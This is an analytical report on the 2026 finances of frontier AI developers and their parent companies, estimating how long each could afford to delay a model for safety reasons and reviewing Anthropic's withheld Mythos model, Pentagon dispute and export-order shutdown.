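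OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, warned other executives that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue and user numbers did not grow fast enough, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tangermann's *OpenAI in Shambles as IPO Looms*. OpenAI had missed several revenue targets and its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. Friar and the chief executive, Sam Altman, replied jointly that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can".

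The two executives were responding to the suggestion of a rift, and they could agree to buy as much as the company can afford while disagreeing about how much that is. Growth has since picked up. Revenue rose by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI says ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users. But the 2027 plan depends on revenue tripling again, so the danger Friar reportedly described remains.

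### The money raised in 2026 and its conditions

| Investor | Amount | Condition | Paid by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first part | $15bn | Due by 31 March | All |
| Amazon, second part | $35bn | A listing or an undisclosed milestone | All |
| SoftBank | $30bn | Fixed dates and routine closing conditions | All |
| Nvidia | $30bn | Three instalments | Final payment not publicly confirmed |
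| Others in the March round | About $12bn | None reported | Presumably all |
| New round in November | Up to $20bn | Investors still have to agree | About $15bn raised |

Amazon's second payment was the largest conditional part of the March round, at 29% of the total. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described the condition as a stock market listing or a technological milestone. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) had earlier relayed a report that the milestone could be artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. GeekWire examined Amazon's securities filings, in which Amazon blacked out the milestone. The filings show that Amazon could buy the shares at any time, but that OpenAI could force it to buy only after one of the two events. The obligation would have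 expired at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies ended a separate agreement to work together.

On those terms, a safety delay could have held back $35 billion. If the milestone depended on a new model, postponing the model would have postponed the money. Postponing the listing would have removed the other way to get the money. A dispute over the companies' joint work could also have cancelled the commitment, even if OpenAI was close to meeting a condition.

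Amazon paid early. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that it invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after the end of June, without giving a reason. OpenAI had not listed, and LiFO's *Amazon*, relaying the Financial Times, says neither of the reported conditions had been met. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June, but under the terms GeekWire describes, Amazon did not have to pay until OpenAI made the filing public.

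Amazon probably paid because the shares had become a bargain. It could buy at the March price, and by September investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion, about 40% higher. Amazon also wanted OpenAI to use its chips. An investor with the right to buy at an old price has little reason to do so once the company's value falls below it, so Amazon's early payment is weak evidence that conditional money would arrive during a crisis.

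In an earlier example from March 2025, up to $30 billion of a SoftBank investment depended on OpenAI reorganising its profit-making arm, according to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI completed the reorganisation in October, and SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) confirms that SoftBank paid the rest of its share in December. The condition concerned OpenAI's legal structure, so a delayed model would not have affected it.

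SoftBank's 2026 funding was even more secure. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) scheduled three payments of $10 billion for April, July and October. A listing could have brought the last two forward, but without one they were still due on schedule. SoftBank made the final payment on 1 October, according to CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI*.

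By December, a late model or a late listing would hold back little of the money already promised. A delay could still affect the November round, because OpenAI is still trying to persuade investors to join it. OpenAI had received the first $11 billion by 6 November (Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026)), and the total has since reached about $15 billion. If the last $5 billion never arrived, OpenAI would lose less than a month of delay capacity in the more expensive scenarios below. The difficulty of raising that money is more worrying, because it suggests that later, larger rounds may also be hard to fill.

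### Debt that partners carry

OpenAI had little debt of its own in late 2025, but its partners had borrowed about $100 billion to build and equip data centres for it. A senior OpenAI executive described the strategy to The Irish Times as "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?"

In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia guaranteed 20-year leases on nine buildings in Ohio that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing for OpenAI. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reports that Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI did not pay. Each guarantee starts only when its building is ready, the first in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia has not yet had to pay anything under its guarantees.

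These leases would not strain OpenAI's finances during a delay in 2027, but one lasting into 2028 could coincide with the first rent payments. As with Anthropic's chip leases, OpenAI would still owe the rent despite the guarantee.

Partners can also strain OpenAI's finances. SoftBank borrowed heavily to invest in OpenAI, and one of its loans, for $10 billion, is tied to the value of OpenAI's shares. If the shares fell sharply, SoftBank might have to put up collateral or repay early, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). The same fall would make it harder for OpenAI to find other investors, so OpenAI could lose SoftBank's help when it most needed it. SoftBank has some protection, with a cash position of about $32 billion by its own definition at the end of September and debts well below its limit relative to its holdings.

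Large announcements can also create obligations for OpenAI. Stargate, its data centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, had a headline budget of $500 billion. *Facing $14B losses in 2026, OpenAI is now seeking $100B in funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the partners had actually committed $52 billion of equity, including $19 billion from OpenAI. There is no public figure for how much of its share OpenAI has already paid, and whatever it still owes would reduce the cash it could spend on a delay.

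OpenAI's own borrowing options are limited. Its credit line would cover about three weeks of costs at the third-quarter rate. The major credit rating agencies have not rated its debt, which makes loans more expensive, as Dina notes.

### The postponed listing

In September, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that some experts thought OpenAI was also worried about how the stock market would value its large losses, and TechCentral.ie connects the postponement to Anthropic's listing. Safety and money could both have played a part. If safety was the main reason, the postponement was an unusual example of a costly safety decision, because it delayed raising new capital rather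 than releasing a product.

The decision could also have held back the last $21.3 billion of Amazon's investment if Amazon had not already paid it. Because of its timing, the postponement cost much less than it would have in June.

A public listing could add a lot of financial slack, though less than the headline valuation suggests. Dina reports that two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion. If OpenAI sold 5% of the company at that valuation, less the 35% discount used earlier for strained markets, it would raise about $41 billion. That would cover a little over five months at a burn of $7.8 billion a month.

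### A range for delay capacity

The calculation starts on 1 January 2027. OpenAI had about $40 billion at the start of 2026. Adding the $122 billion round and the $15 billion raised in November, then subtracting $45 billion of burn, leaves $132 billion. The credit line brings OpenAI's liquid funds to about $137 billion. This assumes that Nvidia's final instalment arrives by the end of 2026.

OpenAI will spend $145 billion in 2027, or $12.1 billion a month, if it has to carry out its whole plan for the year. If it can cancel or postpone every planned increase, it might hold costs at the third-quarter level of $7.0 billion a month. That figure is revenue plus the operating loss before stock-based compensation. Operating costs only approximate cash payments, but the third-quarter loss annualizes to about $44 billion, close to the reported cash burn of $45 billion.

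The minimum balance is again three months of costs. Revenue starts at $4.3 billion a month, based on the $13 billion that OpenAI expects in the fourth quarter. It grows only in the first two scenarios.

| Scenario | Monthly revenue | Monthly costs | Monthly burn | Delay capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2027 forecast is right | $8.8bn | $12.1bn | $3.3bn | 30 months |
| Burn exceeds the forecast by as much as in 2026 | $8.8bn | $14.8bn | $6.0bn | 15 months |
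| Level revenue, whole plan unavoidable | $4.3bn | $12.1bn | $7.8bn | 13 months |
| Level revenue, half the increase avoidable | $4.3bn | $9.5bn | $5.2bn | 21 months |
| Level revenue, whole increase avoidable | $4.3bn | $7.0bn | $2.6bn | 44 months |
| Revenue down 25%, whole plan unavoidable | $3.3bn | $12.1bn | $8.8bn | 11 months |
| Revenue down 25%, whole increase avoidable | $3.3bn | $7.0bn | $3.7bn | 31 months |

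The first scenario is a poor guide to a long delay, because OpenAI would have to triple its revenue while holding back the models meant to bring in new customers. The longest figures also depend on costs staying level for years. Subtracting the latest figures for 2026 and 2027 from the July plan leaves spending of nearly $300 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, twice the amount for 2027. Even without a delay, OpenAI was on track to use up the money from the March round by 2028, according to the Financial Times.

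A short delay looks affordable in every scenario. If OpenAI could not cut any of its planned spending and its revenue stayed flat, a six-week delay would use up about $11 billion, or 8% of its liquid funds.

The next table starts from the 21-month scenario and changes one uncertain input at a time.

| Uncertain input | Values tested | Delay capacity | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the planned cost increase that OpenAI can avoid | None to all | 13–44 months | 31 months |
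| Revenue during the delay | 25% lower to 25% higher | 17–26 months | 9 months |
| Minimum balance | Six months of costs to three | 15–21 months | 6 months |
| Cash at the start of 2027 | $120bn to $132bn | 19–21 months | 2 months |
| Credit line | Unavailable to fully available | 20–21 months | 1 month |

The lower cash figure assumes that OpenAI had exactly $100 billion at the end of September and burned $15 billion in the fourth quarter. The source for OpenAI's cash is weak, but a list of the company's unavoidable payments would narrow the range much more than a better cash source would.

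Some of the contracts behind those payments are public in outline. GeekWire reports that OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and expanded a $38 billion deal with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years. These totals don't show how much falls due in 2027, or whether OpenAI must pay for capacity it doesn't use. TechCentral.ie mentions criticism of the company's "non-binding spending commitments". Such commitments would be a risk for suppliers counting on the money, but would give OpenAI more room to delay. A prospectus for the 2027 listing would probably settle much of this, as Anthropic's filings did by dividing its commitments by due date.

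## Developers owned by larger companies: Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Some frontier developers have no bank balance of their own. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Superintelligence Labs belongs to Meta, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 all three parents spent more cash than they took in, so it is no longer safe to assume that a rich parent could pay for almost any delay. Alphabet could still afford a long delay, and Meta could pay for one by building slightly fewer data centres. SpaceX, whose largest known customer is Anthropic, probably needs to raise money by the spring even without a delay.

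### Why a parent's money is not its AI unit's slack

An AI unit's financial slack is the amount its parent company will let it lose. The parent can protect the unit well because most of the parent's income comes from other businesses. Google's advertising brought in $82 billion in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Most of that revenue would presumably continue if the next Gemini model were six months late, whereas Anthropic has no comparable second business.

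A parent company also has other uses for its cash. In the same quarter Alphabet paid $5.2 billion towards a European fine, and SpaceX is still developing its Starship rocket. Google also rents out computing capacity and sells its own AI chips, and its cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion. If DeepMind wanted more chips for safety research, it would be competing with paying customers.

Parent companies answer to shareholders, who can react badly to spending on AI. *Meta to raise $30 billion in its biggest bond sale* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025) reported that Meta's shares fell by more than 11% in a day in October 2025, when its costs were growing faster than its revenue. Alphabet's shares fell by about 10% in after-hours trading a year later, when it reported disappointing profits and a sharp rise in AI spending. Investors who dislike the spending might welcome a pause in it, but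 they would probably object to paying for chips that earned nothing.

Shareholders can't always overrule the person in charge. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the company's listing. Meta is creating a class of non-voting shares partly so it can issue more stock while Mark Zuckerberg keeps control. A founder with that much power can accept a costly delay despite other shareholders' opposition, or refuse one that the AI unit's staff want.

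In October 2026 Alphabet announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model with advanced hacking-related skills, and said that only a group of trusted cyber defenders would get it at first. Alphabet gave up some early sales for safety, but outsiders can't tell how much because it doesn't publish Gemini's revenue.

### The parents' cash in late 2026

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on buildings and equipment (capital spending). The table covers the third quarter of 2026 unless otherwise noted. Meta's figures come from Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026) and The Tribune's *Meta targets up to USD 95 billion in capital offerings*. Most of SpaceX's figures come from Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*.

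| | Alphabet | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6bn | $64.6bn | $14.6bn |
| Operating cash flow | $42.3bn | $97bn over nine months | About $9.6bn |
| Capital spending | $51.4bn | $135bn–145bn forecast for 2026 | $19.6bn |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1bn | −$2.1bn | −$10.0bn |
| Cash and securities | $265.1bn | $82.5bn | $51.0bn after subtracting debt and leases |
| Borrowing | $28.7bn of new notes | $80.9bn of long-term debt | $25bn of notes sold in the second quarter |
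| New shares | $12.4bn sold, from offerings of up to $84.75bn | Up to $95bn planned | $85.7bn raised in June |

Alphabet's free cash flow was $24.6 billion a year earlier. The European fine explains part of the fall, but free cash flow would still have been negative without it. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* reports that analysts expect free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027. Alphabet plans to spend significantly more in 2027 than the $195 billion to $205 billion it forecasts for 2026.

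Alphabet burned cash in the third quarter, but it could have avoided this by cutting its capital spending by 18%. If it cut nothing and kept a minimum balance of three months' costs, its delay capacity under the formula would be about 42 months.

Alphabet's profits are a worse guide to its financial slack. It earned $200.9 billion in nine months on revenue of $357.3 billion, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). A profit that large almost certainly includes big paper gains on investments. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, so a rise in Anthropic's valuation can increase Alphabet's profit without bringing in any cash.

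Meta's free cash flow turned negative for the first time in more than a decade. Cutting capital spending by about 6% would have closed the gap, but Meta has less than a third of Alphabet's cash and has committed to about $825 billion of future spending, close to Anthropic's total. If it cut nothing, its delay capacity would be about 22 months, compared with 36 for Anthropic at its higher computing bill. This figure understates Meta's financial slack, because Meta could build more slowly and fund itself from its existing business, as far as its contracts allow.

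Meta has changed how it pays for AI. In October 2025 it sold up to $30 billion of bonds and arranged $27 billion of financing with the investment firm Blue Owl for a data centre in Louisiana. In July 2026 it agreed to build a $14 billion site in Texas, with funds run by BlackRock holding 80%. Three months later it sought up to $95 billion from shareholders.

Little of that $95 billion is available at once. About $12.5 billion comes from preferred shares. Another $22.5 billion comes from forward sales, in which a company agrees on terms now but usually receives the money later, when it hands over the shares. Meta has not set the terms of the remaining $60 billion, which it would raise gradually on the stock market from 2027. If a safety delay lowered the share price, Meta would raise less or have to sell more shares.

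SpaceX has the least financial slack. It listed in June at $135 a share and raised $85.7 billion, according to The Primer Desk, then sold its first $25 billion of notes. It told investors to expect $35 billion to $40 billion of capital spending in the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow stayed at its third-quarter level, SpaceX would use up about $28 billion that quarter, more than half of its net cash. Hargreaves Lansdown's analysts think it must raise more within six months, though on an optimistic view it could fund itself by 2028. SpaceX also hopes to add 10 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, which would cost $300 billion to $500 billion at the analysts' estimate of $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt.

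AI is the main reason for the strain. It accounted for $16.4 billion of SpaceX's $19.6 billion of capital spending in the third quarter (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). Starlink, the satellite business that was supposed to provide a financial cushion, can't pay for building on this scale. Selling more shares may not be easy either. In August they were more than 50% below their post-listing peak, according to the broker XTB.

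### The $40 billion equipment lease

In October 2026 SpaceX arranged for an entity run by the investment firm Apollo to buy about $40 billion of AI chips and other equipment and lease them to SpaceX. Musk wrote that the financing had closed. But according to Infobae's *SpaceX alquilará chips de Nvidia por USD 40.000 millones* (2026), SpaceX reported in its filing only that it had made a binding commitment to sign a lease, which it hoped to do by the end of the year if both sides met certain conditions.

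SpaceX will pay rent quarterly in advance for about five years. Each payment is a twentieth of the equipment's financed cost, plus interest, according to OKDIARIO's *Es oficial*. Once all the equipment has arrived, the payments will be about $2 billion a quarter before interest.

The $40 billion of financing gives SpaceX less slack than headlines may suggest. SpaceX avoids paying for the chips up front, which helps its cash flow in early 2027, but the deal provides no money to cover its costs during a delay. It also adds a fixed bill that SpaceX must pay even if it has no new model and no tenants.

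### How Anthropic became SpaceX's largest known customer

According to Fortune (2026), in early 2026 xAI had more computing power than Grok could use, and Anthropic had more users than it could serve. The two companies signed a deal in May, although Musk had called Anthropic's model Claude "misanthropic and evil" in February.

Anthropic agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips in SpaceX's Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees at the start. The companies had expanded the deal several times by October, raising the full fee to about $3.1 billion a month and the maximum total to $120.5 billion.

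Anthropic could end up paying less than a fifth of the headline figure. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, after which either Anthropic or SpaceX can leave with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would owe roughly $15 billion to $22 billion from December onwards, depending on how the agreements divide the capacity.

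SpaceX was similarly cautious in its own accounts. It counted only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter (SiliconANGLE, 2026), although the Anthropic contract alone would bring in about $45 billion if it ran its full length. SpaceX presumably left out most of the money because its customers could cancel.

Musk has said he wanted the deal to be short-term because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to posts relayed by Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. The prospectus also describes the freedom to move capacity back to SpaceX's own projects as an advantage of the deal.

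### What the arrangement does for each company

An unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, and 34.5% in the third. SpaceX's revenue from this customer rose from about $1.5 billion to $5.0 billion.

The extra $3.5 billion was more than SpaceX's total third-quarter operating profit of $2.8 billion. The AI unit lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter and $1.3 billion in the second, according to Fortune (2026). It became profitable in the third, probably because of Anthropic's rent.

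At the full fee, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter. That nearly equals SpaceX's operating cash flow in the third quarter and would have covered more than half of its AI capital spending. SpaceX will use some of this money to build data centres for other tenants and some to help train Grok, which competes with Anthropic's models.

Anthropic depends on SpaceX too. It spent $5.0 billion on short-notice computing in the third quarter, the same amount that Customer B paid SpaceX. If the match isn't a coincidence, SpaceX supplied nearly all of Anthropic's short-notice computing and about half of its total computing by cost. SpaceX's share of the computing power was probably smaller, since short-term capacity is expensive. Even so, Musk could withdraw a large part of Anthropic's capacity with three months' notice, or threaten to when the companies next negotiate the price.

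The right to cancel helps Anthropic in a safety delay only if the delay is long. A six-week delay would end before the 90-day notice period did, so Anthropic would save nothing. In a year-long delay, it could stop paying $3.1 billion a month after the first three months. But it would hand the chips back to a competitor, which could use them to train Grok, so Anthropic might keep paying for chips it didn't need.

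### How trouble at one company could spread

The same few companies lend to, supply, own and compete with the frontier developers.

| Company | Links to frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | Owns stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX, sells computing to Anthropic, rents it from SpaceX, and competes with both |
| Amazon | Owns stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, sells computing to both and resells Claude |
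| Nvidia | Has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, may buy Meta shares, and supplies chips that most of them use |
| Broadcom | Partly guarantees Anthropic's chip lease, has invested in Anthropic and may buy Meta shares |
| Apollo | Led the chip-leasing deals for both Anthropic and SpaceX |
| BlackRock | Its funds are helping to finance SpaceX's lease and own most of Meta's Texas site |

Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) reports that Google's rental agreement with SpaceX is worth $30 billion. Amazon and Google brought in 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales through their cloud marketplaces and kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that these overlapping roles could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing.

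If Anthropic's revenue fell sharply in 2027 and it gave up the SpaceX capacity, SpaceX would lose $9.3 billion a quarter. An analyst quoted in *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally?* calculated that this is 25% to 28% of the revenue SpaceX has forecast for early 2027. SpaceX would still owe rent on the Apollo equipment. To save cash, it might order fewer chips from Nvidia, which would have less money to invest in OpenAI and others. Alphabet would lose some cloud revenue, and its stakes in both Anthropic and SpaceX would probably fall in value. Apollo and its partners would face weaker tenants in two large deals at once, and might charge the next developer more.

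The damage would depend on the cause. If Anthropic lost customers to a rival, that rival would need more computing capacity and could take over Anthropic's space at SpaceX. If demand for AI fell everywhere, SpaceX would struggle to find another tenant at any price. The same analyst saw no short-term risk to SpaceX's revenue, because Anthropic is short of capacity and has plenty of cash.

Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its share investments in the third quarter, which CNBC attributed to its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic. The loss was about 3% of Alphabet's cash and securities, so it did no serious harm, but it showed that Alphabet's investments in different AI companies can lose value together.

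Musk said in October that debt markets had closed to companies without substantial income outside AI data centres, and he predicted bankruptcies and mergers among more than 200 small firms that rent out AI computing. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with those firms for customers and can show lenders its income from Starlink.

Rating agencies have mostly assessed these links one deal at a time, as KBRA and Morningstar DBRS did with Anthropic's chip leases. A rating of one deal can't show how much a lender would lose if several related borrowers got into financial trouble at the same time.

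Because of these links, a financial shock could reduce several developers' slack in the same month. If AI developers react to a sudden loss of cash as factories and airlines seem to, the shock could weaken their safety work. It would also slow the building of new data centres, which might delay the next generation of models and give safety researchers more time.

### What the parents' accounts leave out

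None of the three parent companies reports a full profit and loss statement for its frontier AI work, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay capacity of Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs or xAI separately from that of its parent.

Alphabet reports results for its services and cloud businesses, which together make up almost all of its revenue. Gemini contributes to both by helping to sell advertising and cloud contracts, and its app has a billion users, but Alphabet publishes no figure for what the models earn or what DeepMind spends. Meta credits AI with improving its advertising, but its overall results don't show whether frontier models contributed to the gains or whether they came only from ordinary recommendation systems.

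SpaceX comes closest because it reports an AI segment, but that segment combines Grok, the social network X and the data centre rental business. The segment's third-quarter revenue was $7.6 billion, including about $5.0 billion in rent from Anthropic. The other $2.6 billion came from Google and other tenants, X, the newly acquired coding company Cursor and Grok. Grok's sales were therefore a small part of the total, and the segment could show a profit even if those sales were far below the cost of training Grok.

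The most useful missing information for judging whether one of these units could afford a safety delay is its computing budget for the next year and who can change it. A unit with a guaranteed share of the parent's chips could wait for test results without losing them. If the parent instead reassigned chips every month to whichever team could show the most revenue, a unit that delayed could lose its computing power even though the parent had plenty of cash.

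## Anthropic's delayed models and lost sales in 2026

Four events in 2026 cost Anthropic sales or put them at risk. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and in November it delayed the training of its next model. In between, the US government barred it from federal work after a dispute over military use, and export restrictions led it to switch off its two newest models for 19 days. Each event probably cost less than a tenth of the money Anthropic had at the time.

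| Event | Dates | Sales at stake | Cash and short-term investments | Share of those funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos held back | February to 9 June | $1.1bn–$2.7bn | About $67bn | 2%–4% |
| Federal and defence bans | From 27 February | $0.45bn itemised, perhaps $5bn if every ban had stood | About $67bn | 1%–7% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off | 12 June to 1 July | $0.2bn–$0.6bn | $132bn | Under 0.5% |
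| Pretraining delayed | November to January or later | $0.8bn–$2.0bn | About $248bn, including the public offering and the private share sale | Under 1% |

Anthropic doesn't publish sales for individual models, so outsiders can't observe what a missing model would have earned. The estimates, except those for the bans, assume that the missing model would have raised the company's revenue by 10% to 25%. That range is a guess, and readers can scale the results to a different one.

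The $67 billion is also an estimate. Anthropic had $131.7 billion at the end of June, but it had raised $65 billion of that in late May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Subtracting the new money leaves about $67 billion. The February balance may have been lower, because Anthropic could have raised part of the remainder during the spring.

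### Four months without Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April and called it too dangerous for the public. In October Amodei wrote on X that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog critical of Anthropic.

The hold ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Its safeguards pass risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model (The Next Web, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*). Anthropic charged $50 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output from the new class, twice the price for its Opus models.

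Anthropic's revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and $16.3 billion in the first half, which leaves $11.5 billion for the second quarter. Two-thirds of each quarter's revenue gives about $11 billion for February to May. If Mythos would have added 10% to 25% to that revenue, holding it back cost $1.1 billion to $2.7 billion in sales.

The true cost of not selling Mythos widely could be close to zero, because Anthropic was short of chips. Selling it widely would have taken computing power from models that customers were already paying for, so Anthropic would have gained only if Mythos earned more per hour of chip time. Mythos's higher price makes that plausible, but a more capable model often needs more computing power per word of output.

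Anthropic's sales grew quickly without Mythos. Particle News reports that annualized revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the end of May. Sales might have grown faster with Mythos, but nobody can estimate the causal effect, because Anthropic withheld the model from the general public everywhere at once, leaving no comparable group of customers who could buy it.

The hold didn't stop Anthropic from raising money either. Investors valued it at $965 billion in the May round, about two weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. They had known about Mythos since April and may have been paying for the sales they expected from it. As long as investors believe a delayed model will eventually sell, its developer can raise many times the revenue it loses to the delay.

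### The dispute over military use

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

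The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems, and told defence contractors to stop doing any business with it.

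Anthropic sued on 9 March. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the losses that the company's executives described to the court.

| Revenue affected | Amount | What executives said had happened or would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | Over $150m a year | Immediate loss |
| Work on a Food and Drug Administration project | Over $100m | Lost when a partner switched to a rival's model |
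| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180m | Disrupted |
| Another contract | $15m | Paused |
| A financial technology customer's contract | $5m | Lost when the customer halved a $10m contract |
| All expected public-sector revenue | Over $500m a year | Could shrink substantially or disappear |
| Anthropic's total revenue in 2026 | "Multiple billions" | Possible loss if the bans stood |

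The first five rows add up to about $450 million, although some of the disrupted deals may have gone ahead later. The last row's total is much larger because Krishna Rao, the finance chief, expected defence contractors and other companies that depend on the department to leave as well. He thought Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from them. If "multiple billions" means $2 billion to $5 billion, the worst case was 3% to 7% of the company's funds.

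Anthropic made these estimates while asking a judge for emergency protection, which required it to show serious harm. Rao's figure also depended on how broadly customers interpreted the ban. But more than 100 business customers were worried enough to contact Anthropic about the ban, and several of the losses the executives listed came from companies with no obvious connection to the military.

The worst case never happened, because the district court suspended the bans on 26 March. On 27 August it ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. A second case concerned a separate designation under another law. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.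 The court upheld the designation on 25 September.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In the meantime, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic has probably lost most of its direct military revenue, since the department said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models (Fortune, 2026).

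The September ruling could make similar refusals expensive for other developers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the judges counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" it, whatever the developer's motive. A company that sells to the Defense Department now has to consider whether training a restriction into a model could lead to the same designation.

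Anthropic's total revenue shows no sign of a large loss. It more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, which was the first full quarter after the ban. A loss of $3 billion would have been 21% of February's annualized revenue but only 9% of the $33 billion that Anthropic took in over the first three quarters of the year, because sales to other customers grew.

That growth doesn't measure what the dispute cost. The March ruling prevented many of its effects, and demand for AI was rising quickly among customers with no ties to the government. Anthropic could also sell the capacity that departing customers no longer used. The publicity may have attracted some buyers while deterring others.

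Rao's warning about fundraising mattered more for financial slack than any of the lost contracts. He told the court that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive to raise money. Less than three months later, Anthropic raised $65 billion, at least 13 times the worst-case loss. It might have got better terms without the dispute, but it could clearly still raise money.

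### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department restricted their export. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government was reportedly concerned about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had found. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

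Anthropic's annualized revenue of $47 billion came to about $129 million a day, or $2.4 billion over the 19 days. Most of that revenue continued because the order covered only two models, and Claude Code, the company's fast-growing programming tool, ran on others. If the missing models would have raised revenue by 10% to 25%, the shutdown cost Anthropic $0.2 billion to $0.6 billion in sales. Even if every customer had stopped paying for the whole period, Anthropic would have lost the equivalent of less than 2% of its cash and short-term investments.

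Comparing sales before and after the shutdown would be almost useless. Three days of sales are too few for a baseline, especially just after a launch, when many customers are only trying a model out. Anthropic also withdrew the models from everyone at the same time, so there were no unaffected customers to use as a comparison group. The shutdown ended at almost the same time as the second quarter, so the lost sales fall in one quarter of the company's accounts and any recovery falls in the next.

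Revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, based on the $16.96 billion that Anthropic reported in its amended prospectus. Some customers may have become wary of relying on a model that the government could switch off. But Mowshowitz points to other possible causes: users disliked three successive versions of Opus, OpenAI's Astra model was impressive, and Fable 5 had data-retention terms that Anthropic discussed as a problem in its prospectus. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate these effects.

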